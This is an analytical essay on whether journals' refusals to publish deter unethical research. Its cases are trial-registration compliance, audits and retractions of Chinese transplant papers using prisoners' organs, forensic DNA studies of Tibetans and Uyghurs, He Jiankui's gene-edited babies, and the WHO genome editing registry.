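Many sponsors still register late. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* (Klatte, Sluka et al., 2023) examined 473 trials that a Swiss ethics committee approved between 2016 and 2020. Companies registered 86% of their trials before the first patient enrolled, while academics and other independent investigators registered 62% of theirs. In a sample of articles from 2024, *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years* (Nelson, Tse et al.) found no substantive differences between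 trials with and without industry funding. Neither study suggests that companies comply less than academics, although companies may be responding to regulators as much as to editors.

Compliance looks worse across medicine as a whole. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Only 53% had been registered on time, even with a grace period of almost 30 days, and about a third of those reported primary outcomes that differed substantially from those registered. Of 60 trials that had not been registered on time, 24 appeared in journals whose instructions required advance registration or compliance with standards that demand it.

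The most direct evidence on enforcement comes from *The BMJ*, an ICMJE member. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted between 2019 and 2021 without properly registering them in advance. Of these, 155 (88%) were eventually published, one in *The BMJ*. Ninety-six appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations, and only 24 of the 155 papers acknowledged the registration problem. The typical trial was published a year after its submission to *The BMJ*, so a refusal may delay authors and deprive them of some prestige, but it seldom keeps their work out of the literature.

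Blanco and colleagues still think that the policy has had a major effect on registration, because researchers fear for their reputations and careers if influential journals refuse their work. They warn that weak enforcement makes this penalty less effective. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* found that 69% of the COVID-19 trials in journals that follow the ICMJE had been registered in advance, compared with 26% in other journals. This difference may have arisen because editors turned away the worst offenders, or because better-organised researchers preferred those journals.

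### Why registration is easier to check than ethics review

An editor can check registration in a few minutes by looking up the trial's number and comparing the registration date with the date the first patient enrolled. The registry, not the author, records the registration date. Researchers sometimes change the start date in the registry to make a late registration look timely, so Blanco and colleagues took enrolment dates from the submitted manuscripts. Registry entries are public, so reviewers, rivals and journalists can check them too. One such entry later helped to expose He Jiankui's experiment.

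Ethics approval usually leaves no public record that an editor can consult. Thousands of separate committees hold the documents, and even a genuine approval letter does not show whether the committee understood the risks or was independent of the researchers. Checking a trial's registration takes much less judgment, because an editor can see whether the entry exists and whether it names the drug and the outcome.

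The first version of the registry requirements shows how hard it is to reduce ethics review to a database entry. One of the 20 items that the editors adopted in May 2005 recorded only whether the study had ethics approval. In February 2006, a list of the countries where the trial was recruiting patients replaced that item. Staff at ClinicalTrials.gov did confirm in 2005 that an institutional review board had approved each trial, so the registration rule gave some support to the ethics rule. However, confirming approval is much easier than assessing the quality of the review.

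*The BMJ*'s records also show that authors' statements can be unreliable. From 2021, its submission form included an optional question about whether the trial had been registered in advance. Of 72 authors who had registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood it, and Blanco and colleagues suggest that others may have feared rejection. They could identify the wrong answers by comparing two dates, without asking the authors for documents.

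## Audits of published papers on transplants and forensic genetics in China

Researchers can audit published papers without a public record of ethics approvals by recording what the authors reported about approval and consent. Wendy Rogers, a bioethicist at Macquarie University in Sydney, led an audit of transplant research from China, where hospitals took organs from executed prisoners for years. China announced that it had ended the practice in 2015, but critics dispute this.

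### What the transplant papers reported

For *Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources*, Rogers, Robertson and colleagues (2019) searched three research databases for papers from January 2000 to April 2017. They included studies in peer-reviewed English-language journals that reported outcomes for recipients of heart, liver or lung transplants in mainland China. The search produced 445 papers in 173 journals, covering 85,477 transplants.

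The team tested each paper against three professional standards, which its members described in the Medical Republic article *Whose hearts, livers and lungs are transplanted in China?* Under these standards, journals should not publish research that uses any material from executed prisoners, lacks an ethics committee's approval, or lacks the donors' consent.

| Information | Papers that reported it | Papers that did not |
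|---|---|---|
| Whether organs came from executed prisoners | 33 | 412 |
| Donors' consent | 6 | 439 |
| Ethics committee approval | 324 | 121 |

Although 73% of the papers reported ethics approval, 92.5% did not report whether the organs came from executed prisoners and 99% did not report donors' consent. Only six papers reported donors' consent, so at least 318 of the 324 that reported ethics approval did not. By the same arithmetic, at least 291 of the 324 did not report whether the organs came from executed prisoners.

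A paper could therefore pass the approval check even though nobody had examined the most serious wrong, the way the organs were obtained. An ethics committee mainly considers the people taking part in a study, who in this research were the patients receiving organs. The donors were usually dead before the study began. A committee could in good faith approve a plan to follow patients after surgery without asking where the hospital got their new livers, and an editor who asked only about approval would not find out either.

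Missing information does not prove that a hospital used prisoners' organs. Some livers come from living relatives, and some authors might have given a satisfactory answer if an editor had asked. But the answers authors did give were not always credible. Nineteen of the papers whose authors denied using prisoners' organs together included 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no voluntary donation programme.

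An audit of this kind measures whether papers report compliance. It cannot show how much research the rules deterred, because it cannot count studies that nobody carried out or that editors rejected. If later papers reported donors' consent more often, surgeons might have changed where they got organs, but they might also have learned what statement editors wanted. Other authors might have moved to Chinese-language journals, which the search did not cover. Unlike the researchers who compared trial registries with ethics committees' files, Rogers and colleagues had only the papers that journals had accepted.

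### What editors found when they asked for documents

After the audit, the editors of *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, asked authors for evidence. One of the papers, from 2016, was about the return of hepatitis C after liver transplants. Its authors had stated that patients gave written consent and that the transplants involved no organ trafficking, and they had published the ethics approval as a supplementary figure.

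That approval was dated after the researchers had begun recruiting participants, as the editors explained in *Retraction* (2019). The document indicated that the committee had not considered a consent form, and it did not say where the organs came from. When the editors asked, the authors supplied donor consent forms but did not clarify the source of the organs or how the donors had died. The first author replied that the team had played no part in donation or surgery and had studied only the recipients. The authors did not provide their underlying data, and the editors retracted the paper over one author's objection.

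The approval was a real document that anybody could read, and a reviewer in 2016 could have found that it was late by comparing two dates. This check would not have revealed the missing information about donors, because the committee had never dealt with that information.

Another *PLOS ONE* paper, published in 2012, studied patients who received livers between 2004 and 2008 but did not describe the donors. When the editors asked, the authors said that most organs transplanted at their centre in those years came from executed prisoners. They did not document any ethics approval, and according to *Retraction* (2019), the first author told the journal that all of them agreed to the retraction. The journal might have received the same answer in 2012 if it had asked directly about the donors then.

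A third paper's ethics statement said that a hospital committee had approved the transplant operations, but the authors did not report whether a committee had approved the study itself. They also wrote that no organs came from executed prisoners and that donors or their families had consented in writing. The editors recorded in *Retraction* (2019) that the authors supplied no documents to support these claims.

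### How much of the record journals have corrected

Rogers and colleagues wanted journals to retract more than 400 papers. Journals retracted or otherwise flagged over 40 soon after the audit appeared, but then progress slowed. By October 2025, journals had retracted only 44 of the 445, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature*. At least 17 others still carried expressions of concern from 2019 or 2020, and editors had neither cleared nor retracted them.

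Much of the recent progress depended on Simone Francis, a volunteer with the International Coalition to End Transplant Abuse in China (ETAC), a campaign group. Rogers and her colleagues did not contact the journals after publishing their audit, but Francis wrote to every journal named in it in late 2024 and 2025. Rogers told Retraction Watch that some journals never replied, but she thought the emails might explain the rise in retractions. Thirteen retraction notices in 2025 cited the audit. Eight came from a single Elsevier journal on 10 October, and the rest of that year's retractions were in four journals published by Karger. In both groups, the authors had not answered the journals' questions.

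An Elsevier representative gave a slightly different account of the publisher's eight retractions, saying that it first learned of the problem in August 2023, when the campaign group contacted the journal. That was more than four years after the audit had named the journal, and the retractions took another two years. By contrast, within six months of the audit, *PLOS ONE* retracted the paper whose authors had admitted using prisoners' organs. Both publishers could read the same published evidence, so the delay depended heavily on whether anyone at the journal acted on it.

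Retractions have continued since Retraction Watch's count. In August 2026 the journal *Molecular Oncology* retracted a 2012 paper about liver cancer patients who had received transplants between 2002 and 2007. The authors reported approval from review boards at two hospitals and consent from patients, but gave no information about donors. *RETRACTION* (2026) cites the audit and notes that all the transplants took place before China had a voluntary donation programme. The editors also found duplicated graphs, some of which an anonymous reader had reported online in 2017, so it is impossible to say whether the missing donor information alone would have been enough for a retraction.

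By then the authors had had credit for the paper for 14 years. Judging by this record, a surgeon has about a one in ten chance of having a published paper retracted, usually long after it could have helped with a promotion. Some journals may also have rejected similar papers before publication, which would make the true risk of refusal higher, but an audit of published papers cannot count those rejections.

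### Chinese journals adopt the general rule

Chinese journals' rules have the same gap as the papers in the audit. By 2018, ten of the 11 journals that Bramstedt and Xu followed required ethics approval and participants' informed consent. None had a policy against data from unethical organ donation, although Bramstedt and Xu had called for such a policy in 2008. Several international journals had gone further. For example, the *American Journal of Transplantation* refused data derived from executed prisoners, and *Transplantation* required authors to confirm that their work involved no organs from executed prisoners.

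Bramstedt and Xu suggest that journals or hospitals that depend on government support might find a specific rule difficult, since an editor would have to say openly which practices were unethical. Editors can require committee approval without accusing anyone, which may help explain why that requirement spread so widely. It also means that the requirement could spread without affecting how hospitals obtained organs.

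Progress on the general rules was uneven too. In 2008, the *National Journal of Andrology* met none of the seven standards that Bramstedt and Xu checked. In 2018 it met only one, a requirement that data be truthful. *Acta Academiae Medicinae Sinicae* dropped its requirement that authors disclose conflicts of interest and its ban on duplicate publication, and the *Chinese Medical Journal* dropped its requirement that patients consent to the publication of identifiable case details. Bramstedt and Xu thought these changes might have been oversights.

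The andrology journal stayed in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index, even though the library expects indexed journals to state that they follow ethical guidelines. Removal would make a journal's papers harder to find, so the library may have more influence over a weak journal than any individual author does. Bramstedt and Xu noted that the library can remove journals but does not disclose when it reviews indexed ones.

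### Refusing donor data from a whole country

The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT), a professional body, stopped relying on authors' assurances about Chinese donors when its board approved a new policy in April 2022. Holm, Fedson and colleagues described the policy in *International society for heart and lung transplantation statement on transplant ethics*. The society would not accept submissions related to transplantation that involved organs or tissue from human donors in China. The policy applied to its annual meeting, its two journals and its transplant registry.

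Holm and colleagues justified the refusal by saying that China's government was the only one still systematically supporting the use of executed prisoners' organs. They cited four sources, including the China Tribunal's judgment. Jacob Lavee, an Israeli transplant doctor, helped to write two of the four as well as the statement, so the evidence was less independent than the number of citations suggests. The society promised to review the refusal every year until it had independently obtained proof that the practice had stopped.

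Under this rule, a forged or irrelevant approval no longer helps an author, because the editor does not consider approvals. In Epoch Times' *Organraub*, Lavee described the policy as practically a complete academic boycott of transplant research from China. He also argued from complicity rather than deterrence, saying that the society and its members wanted to distance themselves from the practice.

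Few other transplant societies followed the ISHLT. In *ISHLT, transplant ethics and forced organ harvesting*, Sharif, Stone and Hughes observed that the ISHLT's statement set it apart from other societies in its dealings with Chinese colleagues. Some of those societies had made supportive statements about China's reforms. Given the lack of transparency, Sharif, Stone and Hughes called blind acceptance of those reforms "a leap of faith". ETAC quotes the passage on its page *Perspective Article published in the Journal of Heart and Lung Transplantation*.

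ISHLT's policy for its 2025 meeting was still not to consider abstracts on transplantation that involved organs or tissue from human donors in China. The society told authors that it would review the policy annually.

In July 2026, after nearly a year of internal discussion, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) replaced its ethics statement and added an implementation framework. The new statement deliberately contains only principles, and the framework guides how the society applies them (ISHLT, 2026). To present a submission under its own name, the society must have "sufficient confidence" that the work fits its principles. The society says it is not certifying the ethical practices of any country or institution. The framework applies first to abstracts for the 2027 meeting, and the society is also building it into editorial review at its two journals (ISHLT,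 2026).

ISHLT did not mention China in the announcement, so it is unclear whether the country-wide refusal still applies. The test covers individual submissions and does not certify countries, which suggests that the refusal may have ended. In its call for 2027 abstracts, ISHLT also encourages authors from underrepresented regions and promises to highlight work from the Asia-Pacific, without repeating the exclusion. However, it refers authors to separate submission policies, where the exclusion appeared for 2025. The society could also keep the refusal in practice, under a rule that names no country, by deciding that it lacks sufficient confidence in any study with Chinese donors. It did not say in the announcement that it had obtained the independent proof it demanded in 2022.

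Whether the society now judges each submission separately matters for deterrence. If it does, a Chinese surgeon who can document voluntary donation has a reason to do so, which a blanket refusal did not offer. The society would then have to decide what a hospital's documents prove when outsiders cannot inspect the hospital, a problem that earlier editors could not solve.

### Whether boycotts changed Chinese policy

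Supporters credit earlier refusals to publish with some of China's reforms. The Epoch Times, a newspaper founded by practitioners of Falun Gong, the spiritual movement whose members are among the alleged victims, claims that international pressure led China to announce a voluntary donation system in 2015, and that medical societies then lifted bans on publishing Chinese transplant studies. If that is right, the societies gave up their leverage in return for an announcement, before anyone had verified the change.

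China reorganised its transplant system in those years. *Legal Framework on Organ Donation and Transplantation in China* (2026), an article in *Transplantation*, describes a nationwide donation programme that began in February 2013. That year, hospitals also had to start using a computer system that allocates organs from voluntary deceased donors by medical urgency, region and compatibility. Some of the refusals came at about the same time. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, for example, published its editorial position on transplant research in 2012. ISHLT's country-wide refusal came too late to have caused any of the changes. Even for the earlier refusals, the timing doesn't show whether the journals had any influence, because other foreign pressure could also explain the reforms, and China's own officials may have wanted them for domestic reasons.

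The size of the reform is also in dispute. In 2019 Matthew Robertson, the statistician Raymond Hinde and Lavee examined official figures on voluntary donation. They found that the growth curves fitted a simple quadratic equation almost perfectly, according to RealClearPolitics' *China’s Forced Organ Harvesting Demands U.S. Response* (2022). Real donor counts would normally scatter around any trend, and the three concluded that officials had falsified the data. If so, foreign pressure may have changed China's reporting more than its hospitals' practices.

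Official figures show no sign that ISHLT's 2022 refusal reduced the number of operations, and hospitals did not need its approval to expand. ECNS's *China's voluntary organ donor registrations exceed 7.39 million* (2026), a report by a Chinese state news service, gives a record 25,799 transplants in 2025, 4.5% more than the year before. Deceased donations rose by 4% to 6,931, also a record. The Chinese authorities attribute this growth to voluntary donation, while their critics would question the figures.

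There is little sign of professional consequences in China. In 2022 Robertson and Lavee published a study of 71 Chinese papers, written by 348 authors between 1980 and 2015, and concluded that surgeons had killed people by removing their hearts or lungs before they had been properly declared brain dead. More than three years later, no Chinese hospital, medical association or health authority had announced an investigation, according to a campaign group's report quoted in Science and Culture Today's *No Consequences for Chinese Doctors Who Kill to Harvest Organs* (2026). According to the same report, only one international professional body had taken a concrete step, by refusing papers that rely on Chinese donors.

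So few took part that this was never a full boycott, and its apparent failure does not show that a united one would fail. The claim that boycotts helped bring about the reforms of 2013 to 2015 is plausible but unproven. The stronger claim that they ended the use of prisoners' organs has much less support, since even the societies and campaigners who favour refusal say the practice continued.

Robertson and Lavee's study also illustrates a drawback of refusing papers. Their evidence came from surgeons' own published descriptions of operations. If every journal had rejected those papers, the surgeons would have received less credit, but outsiders would have lost some of the best evidence of what the surgeons did.

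### DNA from Tibetans and Uyghurs

Forensic genetics, the use of DNA to identify people, is a second test of the approval check. Here the vulnerable people are the research participants themselves, so an ethics committee has no excuse for overlooking them. In February 2024, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, a Wiley journal, retracted 17 papers that used DNA samples from people in China. The Taipei Times reported that this was thought to be the largest group of retractions over human rights concerns.

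One of the papers used blood from 120 Tibetans in Lhasa. Its authors stated that all the donors had given written informed consent and that the ethics committee of Fudan University in Shanghai had approved the work. Several of the authors worked for public security authorities, including those in Tibet. Another paper used blood from 340 Uyghurs in Kashgar, and its authors offered the data as a resource for forensic work.

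Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at the University of Leuven who specialises in DNA analysis, raised concerns about the papers in March 2021. He argued that nobody can freely consent when the police are involved in the research. The journal retracted the Lhasa study on narrower grounds, citing inconsistencies between the consent documents and the published research, and saying that the documents lacked the detail needed to resolve its concerns. The authors disagreed with the retraction.

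The narrower ground is easier to defend because an editor can compare a consent form with a paper without judging conditions in Tibet. But it does not answer Moreau's objection. A better-prepared team with police co-authors could submit a complete set of signed forms without showing whether people had felt able to refuse.

The journal took almost three years to act on Moreau's complaint, and eight of its 25 editors resigned in 2021 after he raised it. Wiley attributed the delay to coordinating between authors and institutions and translating documents. David Curtis, a geneticist at University College London, resigned as editor-in-chief of *Annals of Human Genetics*, another Wiley journal, after the company vetoed a call to consider boycotting Chinese science over ethical concerns. Wiley earns money from the journals and their editors usually do not own them, so an editor who wants to refuse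 a whole class of papers may need the publisher's consent.

The papers may have gone to *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* because stricter journals had become harder to publish in. The journal mainly publishes medical genetics, but it suddenly turned to forensic papers from China as specialist forensic journals faced more scrutiny over such work. Moreau thinks this scrutiny may have pushed controversial studies towards mid-ranking journals outside the field, and Curtis described the journal as a relatively easy place to publish. The timing alone does not prove that the papers were submitted to other journals first.

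The journal stopped considering forensic genetic studies in 2023. An audit of its later papers should therefore find few violations of this kind, but the researchers might still be collecting blood and publishing elsewhere.

Retraction may have more serious consequences for Chinese academics than it once did. The 17 notices appeared days before a government deadline for universities to list every paper by their staff that had been retracted in the previous three years. If universities punish staff whose papers are listed, a foreign journal's decision could damage their careers at home. Retraction is probably a weaker threat to authors who work for the police, because their employers can use a DNA database whether or not a journal publishes the study behind it.

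## The refusal to publish He Jiankui's results

He Jiankui's manuscript about the first gene-edited babies is one of the few refused papers that outsiders can trace, because reporters later reconstructed much of its history.

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and the founder of a DNA-sequencing company, Direct Genomics. As Cohen recounted in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies* (2019), He enrolled eight couples in which the man had HIV. His team edited embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells. The fertility treatment included washing the sperm, which stops a father from infecting his child, so the edit could protect the children only from infection later in life. They could also pass the edit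 on to their descendants. One woman gave birth to twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, in October 2018, and another participant later gave birth to a third edited child.

### How registering the trial exposed it

He Jiankui hoped to announce the births with a paper in a leading journal. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, had helped him plan to publish it alongside an exclusive Associated Press story, a month or two after a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong in late November. Stephen Quake, a Stanford bioengineer who had supervised He's postdoctoral research, advised him to submit the work to a peer-reviewed journal, according to The New York Times' *Gene-Edited Babies*. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) cites an unnamed insider as saying that Quake suggested *Nature* and offered contacts there.

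*Nature* requires authors to register human trials before they submit a paper. On 8 November 2018, He Jiankui posted a description of the trial, its ethics approval and genetic data on the twins to the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry. By about 19 November, the team had sent the manuscript to *Nature*. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, commented in MIT Technology Review's *China’s CRISPR babies* (2019) that He had probably registered the trial then to improve the paper's chances of publication.

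The registry told He on 8 November that his application to register the trial did not meet its requirements, and by 28 November the researchers had not answered its questions about ethics review, consent and funding (Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*). Wei (2018) reported in *China Gene-Editing Scientist's Project Rejected For WHO Database* that the registry eventually rejected the application because the applicants could not provide the participants' data.

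But the registry documents were already online, and Antonio Regalado, a reporter, found them. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) appeared on 25 November, two days before the summit. It used the documents to show that the team had tested fetuses as late as 24 weeks into pregnancy. Ferrell had not known they were online. Within hours of the story's publication, He Jiankui had to abandon his plan, release unfinished YouTube videos and let the Associated Press publish.

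A journal's entry requirement therefore exposed the experiment, although no editor had designed it to do so and it worked only because a reporter was looking. It also worked too late, since the first couples had agreed to take part in June 2017, about 17 months before He registered the trial. If he had registered it before enrolling them, as the registry's own rules required, somebody might have discovered it before any pregnancy began. He could delay registering because *Nature*'s requirement did not affect him until he had a paper to submit.

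### What happened at *Nature*, bioRxiv and *JAMA*

Three people told MIT Technology Review that *Nature* had initially judged the manuscript worth sending to peer reviewers. The journal declined to comment. On 26 November, the day after the story appeared, *Nature*'s editors cancelled the review. According to one person copied on some of the correspondence, they said they did so because He's university had disavowed any knowledge of the work.

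If these accounts are right, a paper reporting the birth of gene-edited children passed the first screening at *Nature*. By the following week the university had changed its position, although the ethics of the work were the same. Reviewers might still have objected, and two years earlier *Nature* had promised extra ethical scrutiny of papers on editing embryos in the laboratory. Even so, the accounts suggest that editors may not notice a serious problem with an author's ethics approval until someone outside the journal exposes it.

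On 28 November, the day of He's talk at the summit, Ferrell asked the editors of bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, whether they could post the work quickly. They said that they might reject it if it described anything illegal or unethical and that they needed 48 hours to decide. Ferrell never replied, so bioRxiv did not refuse the paper. Richard Sever, one of the editors, later said that the server should not become a home for work "that no one else will touch".

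*JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, had sent the manuscript out for review by 3 December. One unnamed source said the journal had asked for it. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, said he was one of 11 reviewers, about three times the usual number, and that *JAMA* rejected the paper in January 2019. He is the only source for the rejection. MIT Technology Review also heard that the review might still be continuing in some form, or that the journal might publish the text as a "rejected" manuscript. Howard Bauchner, *JAMA*'s editor-in-chief, would not discuss confidential submissions.

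*JAMA*, an ICMJE member, could have refused the paper without sending it to reviewers, because He Jiankui had tried to register the trial more than a year late. Bauchner may have thought the subject too important for an automatic rejection. Bauchner believed that embryo editing would probably go ahead and might become good medicine, and pointed out that people had once considered other medical breakthroughs unethical.

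Publication also faced practical obstacles, in addition to the ethical ones. According to one insider, Chinese authorities seized He's laboratory and data in December 2018, and his team of ten dispersed. Nobody was left to answer reviewers' questions or carry out the extra experiments that journals often require. It is therefore impossible to say whether *JAMA* would have published the paper if He had been free to revise it.

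### The ethics certificate

He had an ethics approval form with seven signatures to show editors who asked. He obtained it after applying in March 2017 to the ethics committee of HarMoniCare, a private hospital in Shenzhen. The committee's chair was a hospital administrator who had once been a director of Direct Genomics. After the news broke, the hospital said that its committee had never met to discuss the study and that it suspected somebody had forged the signatures.

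Investigators from Guangdong province also found that He had forged the ethics documents with other people's help, and that he had substituted healthy people's blood for the volunteers' in medical tests, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). Cohen cautioned at the time that the investigators had released no proof and that no outsiders had taken part in the investigation. The case became stronger in December 2019, when He and two colleagues pleaded guilty in a Shenzhen court. *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that prosecutors had shown that the team fabricated the certificate, but did not describe their evidence.

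Even a genuine certificate would have left problems. The chair's past role at He's company made the committee's independence doubtful, and the certificate covered only one of the two hospitals that He said were involved. When Quake asked about this after the births, He replied that the second hospital had signed to acknowledge the first one's approval, but that signature came after the fact and would not have protected anyone.

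The certificate did, however, reassure people who might have raised the alarm. Quake told The New York Times that he thought the project was a terrible idea but urged He to seek ethics approval if he insisted on going ahead, assuming that a refusal would stop him. In June 2017 He sent Quake a document saying that a hospital committee had approved the plan. Quake took this to mean that the hospital was responsible for managing the research, and said he would have acted completely differently if he had seen any hint of misconduct. In January 2018 He also told Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, that a committee had approved the study, but Porteus spent at least half an hour explaining why it was still wrong.

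In the manuscript, He covered ethics very briefly. He wrote that the trial was registered but omitted that he had registered it after the twins' birth, and he gave a false birth date, possibly to protect the family's privacy. The manuscript was useful to an editor checking the ethics mainly because it contained claims that the hospital and the registry could confirm or deny. Asking the hospital about the certificate would probably have exposed the problem, but there is no public evidence that *Nature* did so before the story broke.

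### Prison compared with the loss of a paper

Refusing the paper could not protect the twins, who were born before He submitted it, or the third child, whose mother was already pregnant. Only the expectation of refusal could have stopped He, and there is little sign that he expected it. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. At a dinner in Hong Kong, He said he had met them all. He seems to have thought he could satisfy editors with the right documents, so his case is a poor test of whether a clear and certain refusal would deter someone.

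He Jiankui valued publication enough to try to meet *Nature*'s conditions, but he valued being first to announce the births more. When Quake urged him to let peer review finish, he replied that he did not want to wait six months or longer. Nearly two million people watched online as he presented extensive data from the manuscript in Hong Kong. He did not need a journal to reach that audience, although much of it was hostile.

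The legal penalty was much harsher than the refusal to publish. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The Associated Press' *China convicts 3 researchers involved in gene-edited babies* (2019) reported that one colleague received two years and the other a suspended 18-month sentence. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies* reported that He was also banned from reproductive medicine for life. His university had already dismissed him.

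Punishment of this kind can deter researchers whose motives a journal cannot influence. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reported the court's finding that He had learned the technology could be profitable before he started to use it. In August 2017 he asked Steve Lombardi, a consultant, to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism", based in China or perhaps Thailand. A year later he discussed opening a clinic in China with John Zhang, who ran a fertility centre in New York. Ferrell doubted that money motivated He Jiankui, except as a way to bring about change. Whatever his motive, a ban from reproductive medicine would stop him from running such a clinic in China, which a journal's rejection could not do.

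But He could not have foreseen this punishment clearly. China's 2003 ban on pregnancies with edited embryos was in guidance to fertility clinics that may not have had the force of law. Even three weeks after the births became public, Sixth Tone described the punishment for breaking the relevant rules as unclear. Prosecutors eventually charged He with practising medicine illegally. His prison sentence is therefore weak evidence that the law deterred anyone before 2018, but it gives Chinese researchers a strong reason not to repeat the experiment.

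A country's laws, unlike a journal's refusal, stop at its border, so a researcher who fears a Chinese court can work elsewhere, though other governments can also act. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, said after the scandal that he could edit embryos safely. WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021) recounts that Russia's health ministry announced it would not approve one researcher's planned work after he discussed it publicly. The researcher was apparently Rebrikov. The ministry acted before a pregnancy, which the journals in He's case could not do.

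### The dispute over releasing the manuscript

After the refusals, anyone studying what had gone wrong had to rely mainly on screenshots of He's slides, which he had shown at about three a minute. Kiran Musunuru had seen the full manuscript because the Associated Press consulted him before the news broke. In his MIT Technology Review article, he argued that others should see it too.

Musunuru wanted the manuscript made public mainly for safety reasons. The data indicated that the embryos were mosaics, meaning that the edits differed from cell to cell. Parts of the twins' bodies might therefore have no protection from HIV, and others might have harmful changes that nobody had detected. He Jiankui had not acknowledged this in the text. Musunuru argued that the international committees then drafting rules for embryo editing needed to know about such failures to do their work properly, and that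 Russian authorities needed the same information to judge Rebrikov's plans. In his view, the only reason to keep the manuscript secret was to preserve He Jiankui's chance of publishing it in a journal, and scientists did not owe him that courtesy.

Church's main objection to publishing the paper in a journal was that it could set a precedent for work with inadequate approval, which might encourage other researchers to take the same shortcuts. Bauchner worried that without publication, a study that was scientifically valid but unethical would "stay in the shadows".

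MIT Technology Review polled a dozen experts about what should happen to the manuscript. They disagreed about making it public, but all of them wanted to read it and opposed publishing it in a scholarly journal. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who works with a team that edits embryos, said publication in a prominent journal would bring He notoriety and publicity. Rudolf Jaenisch, an MIT biologist who read the text, thought no self-respecting journal would have taken it anyway.

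The magazine had obtained two draft manuscripts from a source, and it then published excerpts from the one about the twins with comments from four specialists. Fyodor Urnov, a genome-editing scientist, called He's claim to have reproduced the natural protective mutation "a deliberate falsehood", because the edits had produced new variants instead. He's team could have tested these variants in laboratory cells before starting a pregnancy but did not. One of the two embryos had only one edited copy of the gene, which would give partial resistance at best.

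These comments support Musunuru's case for disclosure more than the case for journal publication. The manuscript's value was as a record of failures, which outside experts could explain without a journal's endorsement. The excerpts did not fully settle the matter, since other scientists still could not examine the full data. Church suggested that access to the data might influence how doctors followed up on the twins' health. He Jiankui's team had planned to monitor the girls for 18 years but could no longer do so.

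### Huang Junjiu's paper in 2015

Three years before the twins were born, leading journals had also refused the first report of editing human embryos with CRISPR. Huang Junjiu, a stem-cell researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, had tried to correct the mutation that causes an inherited blood disease. He used abnormal embryos that a fertility clinic had rejected and did not try to start a pregnancy.

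*Nature* and *Science* both rejected the paper. MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first to edit human embryos* (2018) reports that they did so on the grounds that the work did not follow ethics rules and contained little science. In April 2015 it appeared in *Protein & Cell*, a much less prominent English-language journal based in Beijing.

Refusal delayed Huang's paper by a few months at most and did not keep it secret. American biotechnology executives who had seen the text called for a moratorium on embryo editing before the paper was published. When it came out, it caused an international controversy and made Huang known around the world. Some scientists attacked him personally, and the organisers of the first international summit on gene editing, held that December, did not invite him. But when a reporter asked him in 2018 whether he would do it again,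 Huang said that he would.

The refusals did not stop the field either. In 2016, a second Chinese team reported that it had edited CCR5, the gene He later chose, in embryos that could not develop into babies. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Assisted Reproduction and Genetics*, according to Science News' *Researchers edit genes in human embryos for second time*. By late 2018, the MIT Technology Review reporter could find ten papers on edited human embryos, eight of them from China, and such laboratory research had become accepted, if limited.

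Huang found another journal to publish his work and He Jiankui did not, but the differences between their experiments matter more than the journals' reactions. Huang's experiment harmed no child, and many scientists came to regard such studies as legitimate, so an editor in Beijing could plausibly disagree with *Nature* about it. After November 2018, an editor who accepted He Jiankui's paper would have published work that Chinese authorities were investigating and scientists worldwide had condemned. Journals seem able to keep a paper out of the literature when nearly all editors agree about it, but much less able when the ethics are in dispute.

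### The WHO registry

In December 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a committee on the governance of human genome editing. At its first meeting, in March 2019, the committee called for an international registry of such research. Margaret Hamburg, its co-chair, said that WHO would ask publishers and funders to require registration before they published or paid for a study (RAPS's *WHO panel calls for global gene editing registry*). Gènéthique's *The WHO is to create an international registry of genome editing research* reported that the experts had found no other way to penalise scientists who refused to register. Magdalena Skipper, the editor of *Nature*, called the plan "very satisfying".

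WHO launched a pilot registry that August, but it was less ambitious than the original proposal. It collects data from existing trial registries, so researchers do not have to enter their studies in a new system. An industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, welcomed the lighter burden, according to Pink Sheet's *WHO OKs New Genome Editing Registry, Calls For Governance Framework*.

When the committee made its final recommendations in July 2021, the registry was still a pilot and focused on trials of edits that patients cannot pass on to their children. In its recommendations on registries, the committee asked journals, funders and professional bodies to take part in a second registry, for laboratory research on embryos, but did not tell journals to refuse unregistered work. The second registry had no organisation to host it, and WHO's undated *Human Genome Editing Registry*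 page still lists it as a future phase. The page calls failure to register "a fundamental violation" of responsible science but mentions no penalty.

WHO's committee also recognised that registries could be misused, because clinics selling unproven stem-cell treatments had registered them as trials to make them look legitimate to desperate patients. The committee therefore recommended that its registry list only trials with ethics approval. This helps protect patients but makes another experiment like He's harder to detect. WHO has asked authorities not to approve clinical uses of heritable editing, so a researcher planning one would have no honest way to register it. The public learned about Lulu and Nana because the trial was posted late, but a researcher would gain nothing by posting late if journals also refused all unregistered work.

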